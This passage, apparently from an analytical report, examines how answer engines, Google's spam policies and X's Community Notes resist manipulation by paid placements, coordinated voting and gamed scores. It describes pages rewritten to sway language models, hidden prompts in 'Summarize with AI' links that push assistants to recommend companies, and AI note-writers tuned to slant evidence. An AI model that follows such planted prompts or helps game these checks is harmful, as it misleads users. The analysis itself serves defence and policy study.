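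Shopping questions are harder to classify. The web has many pages about the best face cream, so there is no void in the usual sense, but few of those pages come from anyone who has tested the creams. This lack of independent testing might make such questions vulnerable, which would fit the results for GEO itself. When Tang and colleagues asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that advertised through the network. But it doesn't explain why the same assistants so rarely named the network's cat food brands, since neutral evidence about cat food is hardly better.

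The cost of a campaign depends as much on the attacker's freedom to choose the question as on the price of a placement. Someone spreading an invented scandal can pick a detail that no reporter has covered and may need only one page. A bicycle maker that wants to be the answer to "which road bike is best" has to compete with other makers who want the same thing. One maker's 1,185 placements got it named the best in two out of three answers from Wenxin, but Google's AI Overviews still named a rival.

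## Can written rules alone hold against people who study them?

Germain got his hot dog title into AI answers by publishing one page. A service could respond with a rule that it repeats such a claim only if three websites make it. That would be a fair test as long as nobody set up websites to pass it, but the next prankster would publish the claim on three websites.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, lists four ways this can happen, some of which need no opponent. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly, because height and skill are only loosely related. Measuring other things as well can help, because the players aren't gaming the measure. In the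 adversarial form, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also describes, people deliberately game the measure, and they will try to fake any added measurements too.

### When it pays to change the score

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) worked out when gaming a classification rule is worthwhile. Their example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

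The model has two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case. Contestant sees the rule and may change their case from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Jury wants the verdict to fit the case as it was before the change, while Contestant wants to be accepted as cheaply as possible. A contestant whom the rule already accepts does nothing. A rejected one looks for the cheapest y that the rule accepts, and moves there if

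c(x, y) < G

where G is how much more acceptance is worth than rejection. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so their G is 2. This is the same comparison of cost and gain as in the attack-cost formula, except that here the rule determines how far the attacker has to move.

Suppose a service scores web pages from 0 to 100 for reliability, using signs such as references, statistics and a named author. Its model reads only pages that score at least 60. Acceptance is worth $200 to a page's owner, and each faked point costs $10. The owner of a page with a score x below 60 will fake the missing points if 10 × (60 − x) is less than 200, that is, if the page scores above 40. The table shows what happens if the service raises the threshold and faking gets cheaper. The numbers are invented.

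| Price of a faked point | Threshold | Pages that get in once owners game the score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60 | original score above 40 |
| $10 | 80 | original score above 60 |
| $5 | 80 | original score above 40 |
| $5 | 100 | original score above 60 |
| $4 | 100 | original score above 50 |

Raising the threshold by 20 points, which is what $200 buys, puts the real cut-off back at about 60. But a good page that scores 70 now needs ten more points, which cost its honest owner $100, and it loses its place if the owner doesn't know about the score or refuses to raise it. If new writing tools halve the price of a point, the higher threshold fails just as the first one did. At $4 a point, the service would need a threshold of 110, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

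Hardt and colleagues are more hopeful than this example suggests. They found an efficient way to learn a rule almost as accurate as any rule could be under gaming, provided costs work like the price of books, where going from 50 to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

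They also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. For example, a spammer who removes a link to malware loses a lot, because the link is the point of the message. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when these estimates were partly wrong and only a little gaming took place. So a designer can do well by measuring features that attackers would lose a lot by changing.

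That is hard for an answer engine, partly because the prices attackers pay keep falling. The score must also separate good pages from bad ones before anyone games it, and often it can't. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who rewrite a page to suit the model without changing its facts. They add statistics, citations and an authoritative tone, which good pages have too. A fact-check finds nothing wrong with such a page, and a filter against its style would also remove good sources. Following Martinez, Li, Shao and colleagues say that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. No score based on a page's text measures intent directly.

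Keeping the rule secret helps less than one might expect. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models this by having Contestant estimate the hidden rule from examples and respond to the estimate. Commercial GEO companies already work in much the same way. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that repeatedly put similar questions to live answer engines, record which pages the engines cite, and adjust their clients' content to match. If a service hides its rule, these firms have to pay for the queries they use to infer it, whereas X publishes the formula that turns Community Notes votes into verdicts.

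### Rules and standards

A written policy doesn't have to name anything measurable. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a court gives a standard its content afterwards. This distinction doesn't depend on how complicated the law is, since a rule can be one line or a hundred pages.

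Rules usually cost more to write than standards because someone has to settle the hard questions in advance, but they usually cost less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends on the number of cases. Suppose a rule against a certain kind of page costs $50,000 to write and test, and software then applies it for $1 a page. A standard costs $5,000 to write, but applying it takes $10 of a reviewer's time per page. The rule becomes cheaper after 5,000 pages.

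Evasion can make a rule more expensive than a standard. If attackers find a way around the rule after 3,000 pages, the service has spent $53,000 on it, compared with $35,000 for the standard, and now has to write another rule. If the rule lasts for a million pages, it costs $1.05 million, compared with just over $10 million for the standard. A small service might do better with a standard and a few good reviewers. A search engine handles so many pages that even a short-lived rule can be worth writing.

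Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. That clarity is a reason to prefer rules for honest publishers, but attackers use it to find the permitted act closest to the prohibited one. Standards are less predictable, but people can game them too by faking evidence of good faith. For example, a promoter who knows that reviewers look for editorial independence can invent an editor.

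Language models may narrow the difference in cost, since a model can judge a page against a standard for much less than a human reviewer. But if the model and its instructions stay the same, the standard becomes a fixed rule in practice, because attackers can test pages on the model until one passes.

### What changed after the March broadcast

The March 2026 broadcast exposed the ranking-title format. In the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues studied, such titles fell from half of the placements on Bilibili to 18% by September. If Bilibili had banned "top ten" titles in March, the ban would soon have missed most of the network's output.

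The timing does not prove that the network was evading scrutiny. Clients may have wanted something different, and the comparison starts three months before the broadcast, so some of the fall may have happened before it aired. Tang and colleagues also followed 135 accounts that had at least twenty placements both before and after the broadcast. Eighty-one of them lowered their share of rankings, and the combined share fell from 54% to 40%, but the median account changed little. The network also replaces its accounts quickly, and more than half of those that joined in 2025 published no placements in the last sixty days of the study. Part of the overall fall may therefore come from newer accounts with different habits.

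The bicycle brand's campaign is more suggestive. Rankings still made up 87 of its 118 placements from March to August, then it switched suddenly to new kinds of title in September, within days of the regulator's bulletin. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new titles, 16 had posted rankings for the same brand in August. Existing accounts changed at almost the same time, so somebody probably told them to. Showing that the reason was evasion would require the vendor's instructions, or a similar network that kept its rankings when no broadcast or regulator had touched it.

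### Google's standards for spam

Google writes its spam policies mostly as standards with examples. "Scaled content abuse" means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, however the pages are made. Hidden text, such as white text on a white background, is an offence when its only purpose is to manipulate search engines. A few parts work like rules, such as the one that lets a site sell links if it marks them with a particular piece of code. A general clause allows Google to act against any kind of spam it detects, and another covers people who move to a new site to continue an old violation.

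In May 2026 Google extended the opening definition in its spam policies to AI answers. According to Schwartz, in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old text defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating the search systems into ranking content highly. The new text also covers manipulating them into featuring content prominently, and attempts to manipulate AI responses. Under the old wording, a promoter could have argued that getting a brand into an AI summary is different from ranking highly, but the new wording rules out that argument.

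A definition based on purpose would still cover a seller who switched from ranked lists to buyers' questions, because the purpose is the same. But Google still has to find the pages. It relies on automated systems, with human review only as needed, and those systems work from features that a seller can change. The wording of a standard can therefore still apply after many changes of method, while the software enforcing it falls behind.

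### The European dispute over site reputation

Google generally presumes that a page is as good as the rest of its website. A trusted site can rent out this advantage, as when a medical site hosts an advertiser's page about the best casinos. People in the search business call this "parasite SEO", after search engine optimization, the practice of making pages rank well. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, Google introduced a policy against it in March 2024 and widened it that November. A reviewer who found a violation could impose a "manual action", which pushed the offending pages down the search results.

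Publishers objected that the policy harmed ordinary business. News sites earn money from sponsored sections and commission-paying reviews, and Stanciuc notes that a manual action could remove such a section from search almost overnight. In April 2025 the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission that the policy penalized legitimate sites and distorted competition, according to Profit's *German media group accuses Google of unfair search ranking penalties* (2025). The trade body News Media Europe, in *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), said the policy harmed thousands of publishers and served to protect Google's own ranking systems.

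The Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation Into Google’s Search Policy* explains that the law requires Google to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and to rank them on the same terms. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission was concerned because the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate" way for publishers to earn money. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

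Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* called the investigation misguided. The company argued that the policy protected people from scams and low-quality content, and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim, finding the policy valid and reasonable. Google also has a fairness argument, since sites that earn their ranking with their own work have to compete with pages that borrow another site's reputation.

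Some critics of Google took its side on this. PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers' spam revenue while small sites burned* contrasts large publishers, who got an investigation to protect their income, with small independent sites that had lost their traffic because of a Google algorithm. The small sites got a meeting with Google's engineers but no compensation. Equal treatment is therefore a problem for the Commission as well as Google, because large publishers can organize a complaint much more easily than someone who runs one website.

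In August 2026 Google gave way on enforcing its site reputation policy in Europe but kept the policy's principle. From 30 August, manual actions no longer affected results shown to users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). In these countries Google may instead treat the rented section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of an unfair policy and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it. Google called the change an adjustment and warned that too broad a reading of the law could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its results.

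The European version may be the better design in one respect. A manual action punishes a publisher for its purpose, which reviewers have to guess. Separation is meant to remove the advantage that made the page worth renting, so in the model's terms it lowers G, and an honest sponsored section can still rank if it is good. But Google says that separation is not automatic and that the section does not immediately lose the host's standing, so a promoter who needs only a few weeks of visibility may still profit. Having different rules in Europe also lets promoters aim rented pages at European users when those pages would be demoted elsewhere. Google's AI answers use the same ranking systems as its links, so both effects probably extend to them.

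It took 29 months from the first version of the policy to this settlement. The bicycle campaign changed its format within days.

### Why an honest publisher needs written rules

Without written rules, an honest publisher would have to guess what the service allows. During the dispute, Google added detailed guidance with worked examples to its site reputation policy. Google would probably act against an article on cannabis oil in a business publication if the article had no named author or editor, no link from the site's menus, and text copied from a marketplace. It would probably leave alone a freelancer's cooking section with paid links if the news site took editorial responsibility and labelled the links. A publisher can compare its own pages with these cases before signing a contract.

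Written grounds also make an appeal possible, since a publisher has to know what it is accused of before it can answer. Google notifies sites of manual actions and lets them ask for reconsideration. It promises sites in the European Economic Area a quick reply that explains more of its reasoning, and some sites can then take the dispute to mediation. These procedures reduce the harm when the service mistakes an honest site for a spammer, as any effective filter sometimes will, but they don't stop spam.

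The enforcer needs limits too. Google's right to act against any spam it detects helps it respond to new methods, but could also protect decisions made for bad reasons. An operator that wanted to demote a competitor or a critic could call the target manipulative. If it has to name a policy and apply it to similar sites in the same way, outsiders can check its conduct against that policy and its treatment of those sites. In this dispute, the Commission restrained Google's standard, "mainly to manipulate rankings", with one that is no more precise, "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", but the Commission did not own the search engine.

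### Combining standards, penalties and changing tests

Google's site reputation guidance is meant to tell publishers what reviewers consider without giving promoters a formula to follow. Reviewers look at a page's appearance and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. A promoter can still study the list, copy the host's typography and have a language model write fresh text for every site. Responsibility and disclosure are harder to fake. A newspaper editor who has to put their name to a casino page has a reason to refuse it, and readers can see from a clear label that someone paid for the page. A publisher that takes responsibility and discloses payment only to satisfy the policy has still done part of what the policy was for.

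Penalties can also target coordination instead of wording. Tang and colleagues found that accounts in the network kept posting for the same clients in the same weeks even as the titles of their posts changed. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, an account shared 61.5% of its active weeks with another account promoting that client, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been independent. After one account posted about a client, another typically followed within about 24 hours, compared with 90 hours if the timing had been random. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms examine accounts and that regulators pursue the agencies behind them.

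This is promising because coordination, through shared templates and pools of accounts, makes the articles cheap. An agency that staggered its posts and wrote every article from scratch would spend more on each client. But the pattern lasted while public criticism was focused on ranked lists, and nobody yet knows how long it would last if platforms began to punish it. The researchers' rule for recognizing network accounts also matched too many ordinary accounts to justify automatic bans. A milder response would be to count coordinated pages as one source, since an honest writer flagged by mistake would then lose some influence but keep the account.

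Changing the tests can make gaming unprofitable even when each test is weak. Suppose a service has five tests, each of which costs an attacker $100 to pass falsely, and acceptance is again worth $200. If the service always uses the same test, the attacker spends $100 to gain $200. If it picks one of the five at random for each page, preparing for one test gives a one-in-five chance of $200, worth $40 on average, and preparing for all five costs $500. Neither is profitable unless passing a test costs less than $40. The calculation assumes that honest pages pass all five tests without special effort, that no single trick defeats several of them, and that the attacker can't learn which test comes next. GEO companies that constantly question the engines will make the last assumption harder to maintain. Publishers also deserve to know the standard behind the tests, even if the service keeps the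 tests secret.

A defence can also learn new signs of manipulation. Li and colleagues trained a ranking model to rank a rewritten page below both its original and other relevant pages. They then gave the answering model written advice, which a second model revised by comparing successful and failed defences. Across seven rewriting methods and five answering models, the average success rate of attacks fell from 50% to 6%, while the answers kept 94% of their use of honest evidence. The defence needed only 36 examples to build and also worked on attacks not included in them.

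Those are large gains, but the training treats every rewritten page as an attack, even though the facts are unchanged. An honest shop that used the same methods to describe its products could lose its place in answers. The study also limits the attacker to one rewritten page, so it does not test the defence against a network with hundreds of accounts. A service using such a defence would still need an appeals process for pages it demoted by mistake.

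### How far rules go on their own

Rules can drive out attack methods that somebody has already described, especially if the replacement methods take more resources. Li and colleagues cite measurements in which the search stage removed old-fashioned search spam, but manipulation aimed at the language model still worked. Years of rule-writing and filtering made it possible to remove the old spam, and a service that dropped its old rules would make those attacks easy again.

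Written rules are much less effective against false claims that are well presented. Google's site reputation factors cover a page's appearance, quality, authorship and originality. A false medical claim can do well on all of these if a named writer puts it in original words on a tidy page. A rule that forbids false claims would not help, because the service would still have to find out which claims are false.

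Written rules also lag behind new methods, because someone has to notice a method before anyone can write a rule against it. Journalists did this for the hot dog contest and the fictitious Chinese product. Wen and colleagues describe a Microsoft report about "Summarize with AI" links that carried hidden prompts, designed to make assistants recommend particular companies. A list of forbidden tricks for web pages would not have covered these because the instructions were in the link. Google's search summaries were already making public mistakes in 2024, but the opening definition in its spam policies did not mention AI answers until May 2026.

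## Can a crowd-rating system with a public formula withstand coordinated voters?

Because X publishes both the code and the votes behind Community Notes, anyone can work out roughly how many more votes a note needs. Coordinated voters may want to promote a bad note under a post they dislike, or suppress a good note that corrects a post they like. The formula resists promotion much better than suppression.

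### How the formula discounts partisan votes

Volunteers rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | a baseline shared by all ratings, about 0.17 in X's data |
| i_u | how much more generous rater u is than other raters |
| i_n | how helpful note n seems once the other terms are accounted for |
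| f_u·f_n | the match between the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's slant, f_n |

The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no data on anyone's politics, and finds the values that best reproduce those ratings. If two groups of raters keep disagreeing, one group ends up with positive values of f_u and the other with negative ones. On X, f_u usually corresponds to political orientation.

Suppose a note has i_n = 0.4 and f_n = 0.4. For a rater of average generosity with f_u = 0.5, the formula predicts 0.17 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.77. For an equally generous rater on the other side, with f_u = −0.5, it predicts 0.37. The note's slant partly explains a "helpful" vote from the first rater, so that vote counts for less than the same vote from the second.

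Selvam and colleagues describe how a single note is scored when the raters' values are already known. Each rater is a point on a graph, with their viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical one. The line that best fits these points has slope f_n and height i_n at viewpoint zero. A note that only one side likes gets a steep line, while a note that both sides like gets a flat, high one.

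To pass the main test for publication, a note must have an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). X adds other checks, including at least four helpful ratings from each side. It recalculates the scores about once an hour until the note's status locks.

### Nine imaginary votes against every note

The algorithm also pulls i_n towards zero, and the pull is strongest when a note has few ratings. To see how, take the raters' values and the note's slant as fixed. Each rating then leaves a residual e, which is the rating minus μ, i_u and f_u·f_n. The algorithm chooses the i_n that minimizes

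Σ(e − i_n)² + 8.97·i_n²

where the second part is a penalty on large scores. For a note with k ratings, the answer is

i_n = Σe / (k + 8.97)

An ordinary average would divide by k. Dividing by k + 8.97 has the same effect as adding 8.97 ratings with a residual of zero, which Laprevotte calls "ghost ratings". The 8.97 is X's penalty setting, 0.15, times the average number of ratings per note, about 60.

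A note with a mean residual of r̄ therefore passes when r̄ ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k). The table shows how many ratings this takes, and how many more supporters a note that has just passed would need to offset one hostile rating with a residual of −0.5, if the new supporters' residuals match those of the existing ones.

| Mean residual | Ratings needed | Extra supporters needed after one hostile rating |
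|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 72 | 18 |
| 0.4 or less | never passes | – |

At a mean residual of 0.5, the 36 ratings add up to 18, just above the 17.99 required. The hostile rating lowers the total to 17.5 and, because it is one more rating, raises the requirement to 18.39. Each new supporter adds 0.5 to the total but also 0.4 to the requirement, a net gain of only 0.1, so it takes nine to close the gap. A lukewarm supporter's rating, with a residual of 0.3, adds less to the total than to the requirement, so it can push a borderline note back below the threshold.

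These calculations use fixed values, but the real algorithm re-estimates every rater and note together, so an actual vote will have a somewhat different effect.

Without the ghost ratings, a handful of friends could publish a note in minutes, but the ghost ratings also hold back notes that people like. Using his own reconstruction of the core algorithm, Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only on their score. About a third of them would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings that counted after their first day.

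### Hiding a note takes fewer votes than promoting one

Laprevotte also simulated groups of coordinated accounts with established rating histories. The groups tried to publish 10,000 pending notes and to take down 10,000 published ones.

| Coordinated accounts | Pending notes they could publish | Published notes they could take down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
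| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

In the simulation, one account could take down almost a quarter of the published notes, because so many had barely passed. The difference between the two columns is large. The simulation covers the core algorithm without X's other safeguards, so the percentages on the live service are probably lower.

Selvam and colleagues measured promotion on real notes with at least ten ratings and found a similar pattern. Among notes that scored below the median, fewer than ten extra ratings would have pushed 7.0% over the threshold. The figure rises to 10.7% if the attacker's accounts can hold viewpoints as extreme as those of any real rater. None of the notes that volunteers had clearly rejected, with scores below −0.05, could be promoted with so few ratings. The researchers also found that in rare cases a "not helpful" vote raises a note's score because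 it tilts the fitted line, an effect X presumably never intended.

These attacks target single notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked how many dishonest raters it would take to break the whole system. They ran X's public algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, and matched the mix and spread of ratings to X's. Because the notes were simulated, they knew which ones were helpful, which nobody can know for certain about real notes.

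In one version, the bad raters acted independently, voting honestly on poor notes and reversing their votes on helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published no helpful notes at all. The algorithm has a filter that should catch such raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the notes' eventual status less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked well when there were fewer bad raters. At about 12%, though, their votes were changing the notes' status, so their ratings matched the results and the filter didn't remove them.

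In the other version, the bad raters coordinated against notes with one slant. Their effect began to show when they made up about 5% of raters, and at about 20% they hid every helpful note on that side. Notes on the other side were unaffected. Polarization among the honest raters made the attack easier, as did a habit of rating mainly one side's notes. Depending on these conditions, the bad raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to hide 90% of the targeted notes.

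The simulation favours the algorithm by giving every rater a single viewpoint on a single axis, exactly as the formula assumes. It also disadvantages the algorithm by leaving out defences that use information other than the ratings themselves, such as the reasons people give for a rating or whether X had asked them for it. Truong and colleagues modelled the core scoring and the filter, and their data contain only ratings, so they could not test these defences.

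X's data for June 2025 contained 1.15 million raters, so the simulated 5–20% would be about 58,000 to 231,000 accounts. At the $3 per account per month that Selvam and colleagues assume, those would cost roughly $170,000 to $690,000 a month, or less if the accounts were unusually active. Some states could afford that. But the simulated raters were spread over notes at random, whereas a real group can send all its members to the same note. The median note that X publishes has 57 ratings, so seven hostile votes would be 12% of the total.

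### Real campaigns on Telegram

CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, found people organizing such votes in public. In March 2025, an X account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. A note refuting it became visible after about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its roughly 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later the note disappeared. The Tow Center found at least twenty more requests like this, from the same channel and another called The General.

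The timing fits a successful campaign, but notes often disappear without one. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. X later stopped displaying 30.2% of them. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note was visible. People who usually agreed with its author became more supportive, and people who usually disagreed became more hostile. The hostile ratings accounted for a substantial part of the disappearances.

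Chuai and colleagues can't say how much of this anyone organized, because an angry partisan who comes across a note leaves the same rating as a subscriber who followed a link from Telegram. Notes on political and health posts, and on posts by influential people, disappeared more often. A manipulator would most like to remove those notes, but ordinary readers are also most likely to argue about them.

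The Telegram case also shows a weakness in measuring security by the price of fake accounts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) reports that X requires contributors to have been active for six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record. Someone building a hundred fake accounts has to meet those conditions a hundred times. A channel with 160,000 real subscribers may already have many followers who meet them, and can get their votes without paying for any accounts.

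### X's safeguards mostly work against promotion

The closest thing to a reply from X is the paper by Selvam and colleagues, which X staff helped write. The paper cites the simulation by Truong and colleagues as complementary work and doesn't dispute the results. It also describes several safeguards outside the core formula.

X looks for accounts that tend to vote together, and it can discard their ratings or rescore a note without them. A group that reuses its accounts on many notes becomes easier to spot. X also rescores notes without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to wait for more ratings.

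After the study, X added what it calls population sample filtering. Contributors normally choose which notes to rate, but X also asks some of them for ratings. An attacker can't make X ask the accounts it controls, however many it sends to a note. X now calculates a second score from the ratings it requested and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much.

The sampling check, the rescoring without very active raters and the minimum number of helpful votes from each side can only hold a note back, so they help when a group promotes a note but don't restore a good note that a group has voted down. Detecting accounts that vote together could help in both cases, although followers who respond to a single appeal may have little shared voting history to detect.

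A wrongly promoted note is also more likely to be corrected than a wrongly suppressed one. Selvam and colleagues point out that once a bad note is public, more people see it and may vote it off again. A hidden note attracts few new ratings, so a wrongly suppressed note can easily stay hidden until it locks.

### Late notes and AI writers

Delaying a note can be enough to protect a false post. Truong and colleagues cite research showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes proposed up to January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Studies that Laprevotte reviews found that notes usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred. An attacker who adds another day may therefore get nearly all of the post's engagement before the note appears.

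The problem is worst in a crisis. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes five prominent accounts that spread falsehoods during the 2024 Southport riots in Britain and drew more than 430 million views. Only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note.

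Since July 2025 X has let outsiders connect AI systems that write notes, which human volunteers then rate like any others. This speeds up the writing, but ratings are in short supply. If AI writers propose many more notes and the number of volunteers stays the same, each note will get fewer ratings. That could also weaken the safeguard against small groups, because X scales the ghost ratings to the average number of ratings per note. If that average fell from 60 to 30, a note with a mean residual of 0.8 would need five ratings to reach the threshold instead of nine.

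The Oversight Board worries that manipulators could tune an AI writer to select and frame evidence in their favour while sounding neutral. It also warns that similar models may produce similar notes and crowd out minority views. A slanted AI note still needs votes from both sides, so human raters remain a check on it. AI systems that run voting accounts would be a more serious problem, and the Board expects such systems to make it easier to manage accounts on a large scale.

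### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal is meant to publish good notes sooner and make them harder to vote down. It keeps X's estimates of the raters but drops the fixed threshold. Instead, a note should appear if its votes are stronger than those behind notes X has already published.

For each side of the viewpoint axis, the rule records the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters far from the centre. That makes eight measurements. One note "dominates" another if it has at least as much support, as many raters and as many far-from-centre raters on each side, and no more opposition on either. The subject of the notes doesn't matter. The rule publishes a note if:

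1. it dominates at least five notes that X published in the past;
2. no note that X rated "not helpful" dominates it;
3. its total support reaches a minimum, worth about eight typical ratings;
4. all of this remains true after adding one hostile rating of the greatest possible weight to either side.

The last condition is the opposition margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five published notes each had an opposition weight of 2 on one side, and a new note has a weight of 1.5 there and is stronger on everything else. If the heaviest hostile rating weighs 0.8, one such vote would raise the new note's opposition weight to 2.3, and it would no longer dominate the five. The new note therefore has to wait until it would still dominate five notes after such a vote.

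Laprevotte proves that one additional hostile vote can't make a published note fail the first three conditions. He also proves that adding a supportive vote never counts against a note, which isn't true of X's formula. Both proofs take the raters' values and the record of past decisions as fixed. The first guarantee covers only one added hostile vote, so two can be enough to make a note fail. It also doesn't cover people who change earlier votes, or attackers who vote on other notes to influence the values the algorithm assigns to their accounts. If X kept adding to the record, a manipulator could also create weak precedents. Each badly supported note that was published would make the next one easier to publish, although the requirement for five precedents would slow this down.

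He tested the rule by replaying X's public data in chronological order, using notes from before 10 November 2025 as precedents and judging 857,256 later ones. The rule published 105,019 notes, compared with X's 91,670. These included 75.4% of the notes X had published and 35,945 that it had not. When both published a note, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, after allowing for X's processing delays. The average lead was 9.3 hours because X took very long to publish some notes.

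Ratings that X had requested gave an independent check on quality. They were 85.8% helpful for the added notes and 86.5% helpful for notes that only X published, a difference that could be due to chance. For all of X's published notes, they were 90.8% helpful. About a third of the notes that the rule added early no longer met its conditions when their status locked. Removing every added note that failed at locking would leave 22,351 added notes, with ratings as good as those of X's own notes.

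The security results are mixed. The table compares X's core algorithm with a combination in which either the core or the new rule can publish a note. The last column adds a further margin by requiring a note to qualify even without one of its supporters.

| Attack with established accounts | Core alone | Core or precedent rule | With the supporter margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account takes down a note | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
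| Five accounts take down a note | 66.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| Ten accounts take down a note | 82.9% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| Five accounts promote a note | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| Ten accounts promote a note | 18.3% | 48.0% | 43.5% |

The rule protects well against a single opponent but very little against ten. It also makes promotion by five accounts more than four times as likely to succeed. Laprevotte notes that his test gave attackers more weight under the new rule than under X's, so the real increase may be smaller. The supporter margin restores some of the protection against promotion, but it cuts the added notes to 19,927 and the median lead to about ten minutes.

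X could reasonably try the rule on a small share of notes, with its existing safeguards on, because a replay can't show how people would have voted if hidden notes had been published. Chuai and colleagues found that publication changes the voting a great deal.

### Meta's closed version

Meta built its own Community Notes from X's public code but has not given outside researchers access to its algorithm or data. It told the Oversight Board that it couldn't say exactly how many helpful ratings a note needs to be published. In its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta asked the Board to exclude the algorithm's operation from its review because the product was still in testing. The Board received some overall figures in confidence and had to rely mainly on research about X.

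Laprevotte appears to be mistaken in reporting that Meta judged its own system too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand, because the opinion he cites is the Board's. The Board had "serious doubts" about how far notes that appear late and in small numbers could deal with harmful misinformation. Meta had published only about 6% of proposed notes by September 2025. The Board also advised Meta to leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of the expansion until data showed that its safeguards worked.

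Meta told the Board that it had found no coordinated gaming. Its response in *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, doesn't call the system slow or easy to manipulate. By September, Meta's *Community Notes* had announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, where Meta will start publishing notes once it is confident that the product works well.

Some of Meta's precautions are sensible. It admits contributors gradually and at random from a waiting list, and their votes count only after they have rated ten notes. It also doesn't plan to accept notes submitted by AI systems. Meta found no gaming, but nobody outside the company can check whether it missed any. Meta has said it will publish data comparable to X's, which would let researchers check.

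### What each side gets from the public formula

The public code and data help attackers mainly with promotion, because X's files let them check whether the algorithm has placed their accounts on opposing sides. Suppression requires much less knowledge. Shadow of Ezra's subscribers only had to press "not helpful", so keeping the formula secret would not have stopped them.

Defenders have used the same files to measure how often notes disappear, find weaknesses in the scoring and test a replacement on hundreds of thousands of real notes. X put its sampling check into service before Selvam and colleagues published the attack it was designed to stop. X's *Open-source code* explains how to reproduce the live service's scores. Doing so takes a powerful computer, and Selvam and colleagues used one with a terabyte of memory. X's terms also forbid outsiders to train models on the text of notes, which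 will deter honest researchers much more than attackers.

On this evidence, X is right to keep the formula public. The core formula alone can't withstand a coordinated group, but most published notes are vulnerable to suppression because only a few votes keep them above the threshold, and secrecy wouldn't change that. The sampling check works even if attackers fully understand it, because X decides whom to ask. X could also use the check to keep a note visible when the people it asked still find the note helpful but those who sought it out do not. It would first need to ask more people, because many notes have too few ratings from people X asked to judge.

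## What does a standing red team add, and how should it be set up?

X could add its sampling check in time because Selvam and colleagues had attacked the system themselves. A standing red team does such work permanently, with a mandate to attack the service and report which attacks work. Passing a single test before release is weak evidence that the service can withstand an adversary who adapts.

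### What 300 clean tests prove

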